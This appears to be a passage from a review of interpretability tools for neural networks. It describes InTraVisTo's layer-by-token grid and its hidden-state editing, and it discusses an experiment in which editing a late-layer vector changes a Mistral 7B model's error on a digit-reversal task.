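DeepSeer's users can change the words of a text and watch the trace, but they can't change the hidden state itself. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present an interactive tool for transformers that allows this. It shows a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the vector there comes closest to predicting. A second display draws bands between the cells to show how much each part of the network contributes to the result. The user can then pick any cell and replace one word's contribution to its vector with another's:

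$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the vectors of the two words, scaled to length 1.

Brunello and colleagues asked a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the first wrong digit, the grid showed that one component had produced the correct 8 near the top of the network, but the model still output a 3. When they injected an 8 there, the model wrote 432348313, which is the correct answer followed by an extra 3.

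The injection confirms that the output depends on that vector. It doesn't explain why the model produced 3 instead of 8, since writing the right answer into a late layer would often correct the output whatever caused the error. It would be more informative to inject the 8 at successively earlier layers and note where it stops having an effect.

InTraVisTo shows one text at a time. It doesn't group hidden states, so users can't use it to find other prompts that went through a similar sequence of states, or to check whether the same failure recurs across a dataset. DeepSeer lets users do this kind of analysis for recurrent networks. A comparable tool for transformers would need groups that reflect more than the latest word, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's learned summaries are the most promising source of such groups so far.
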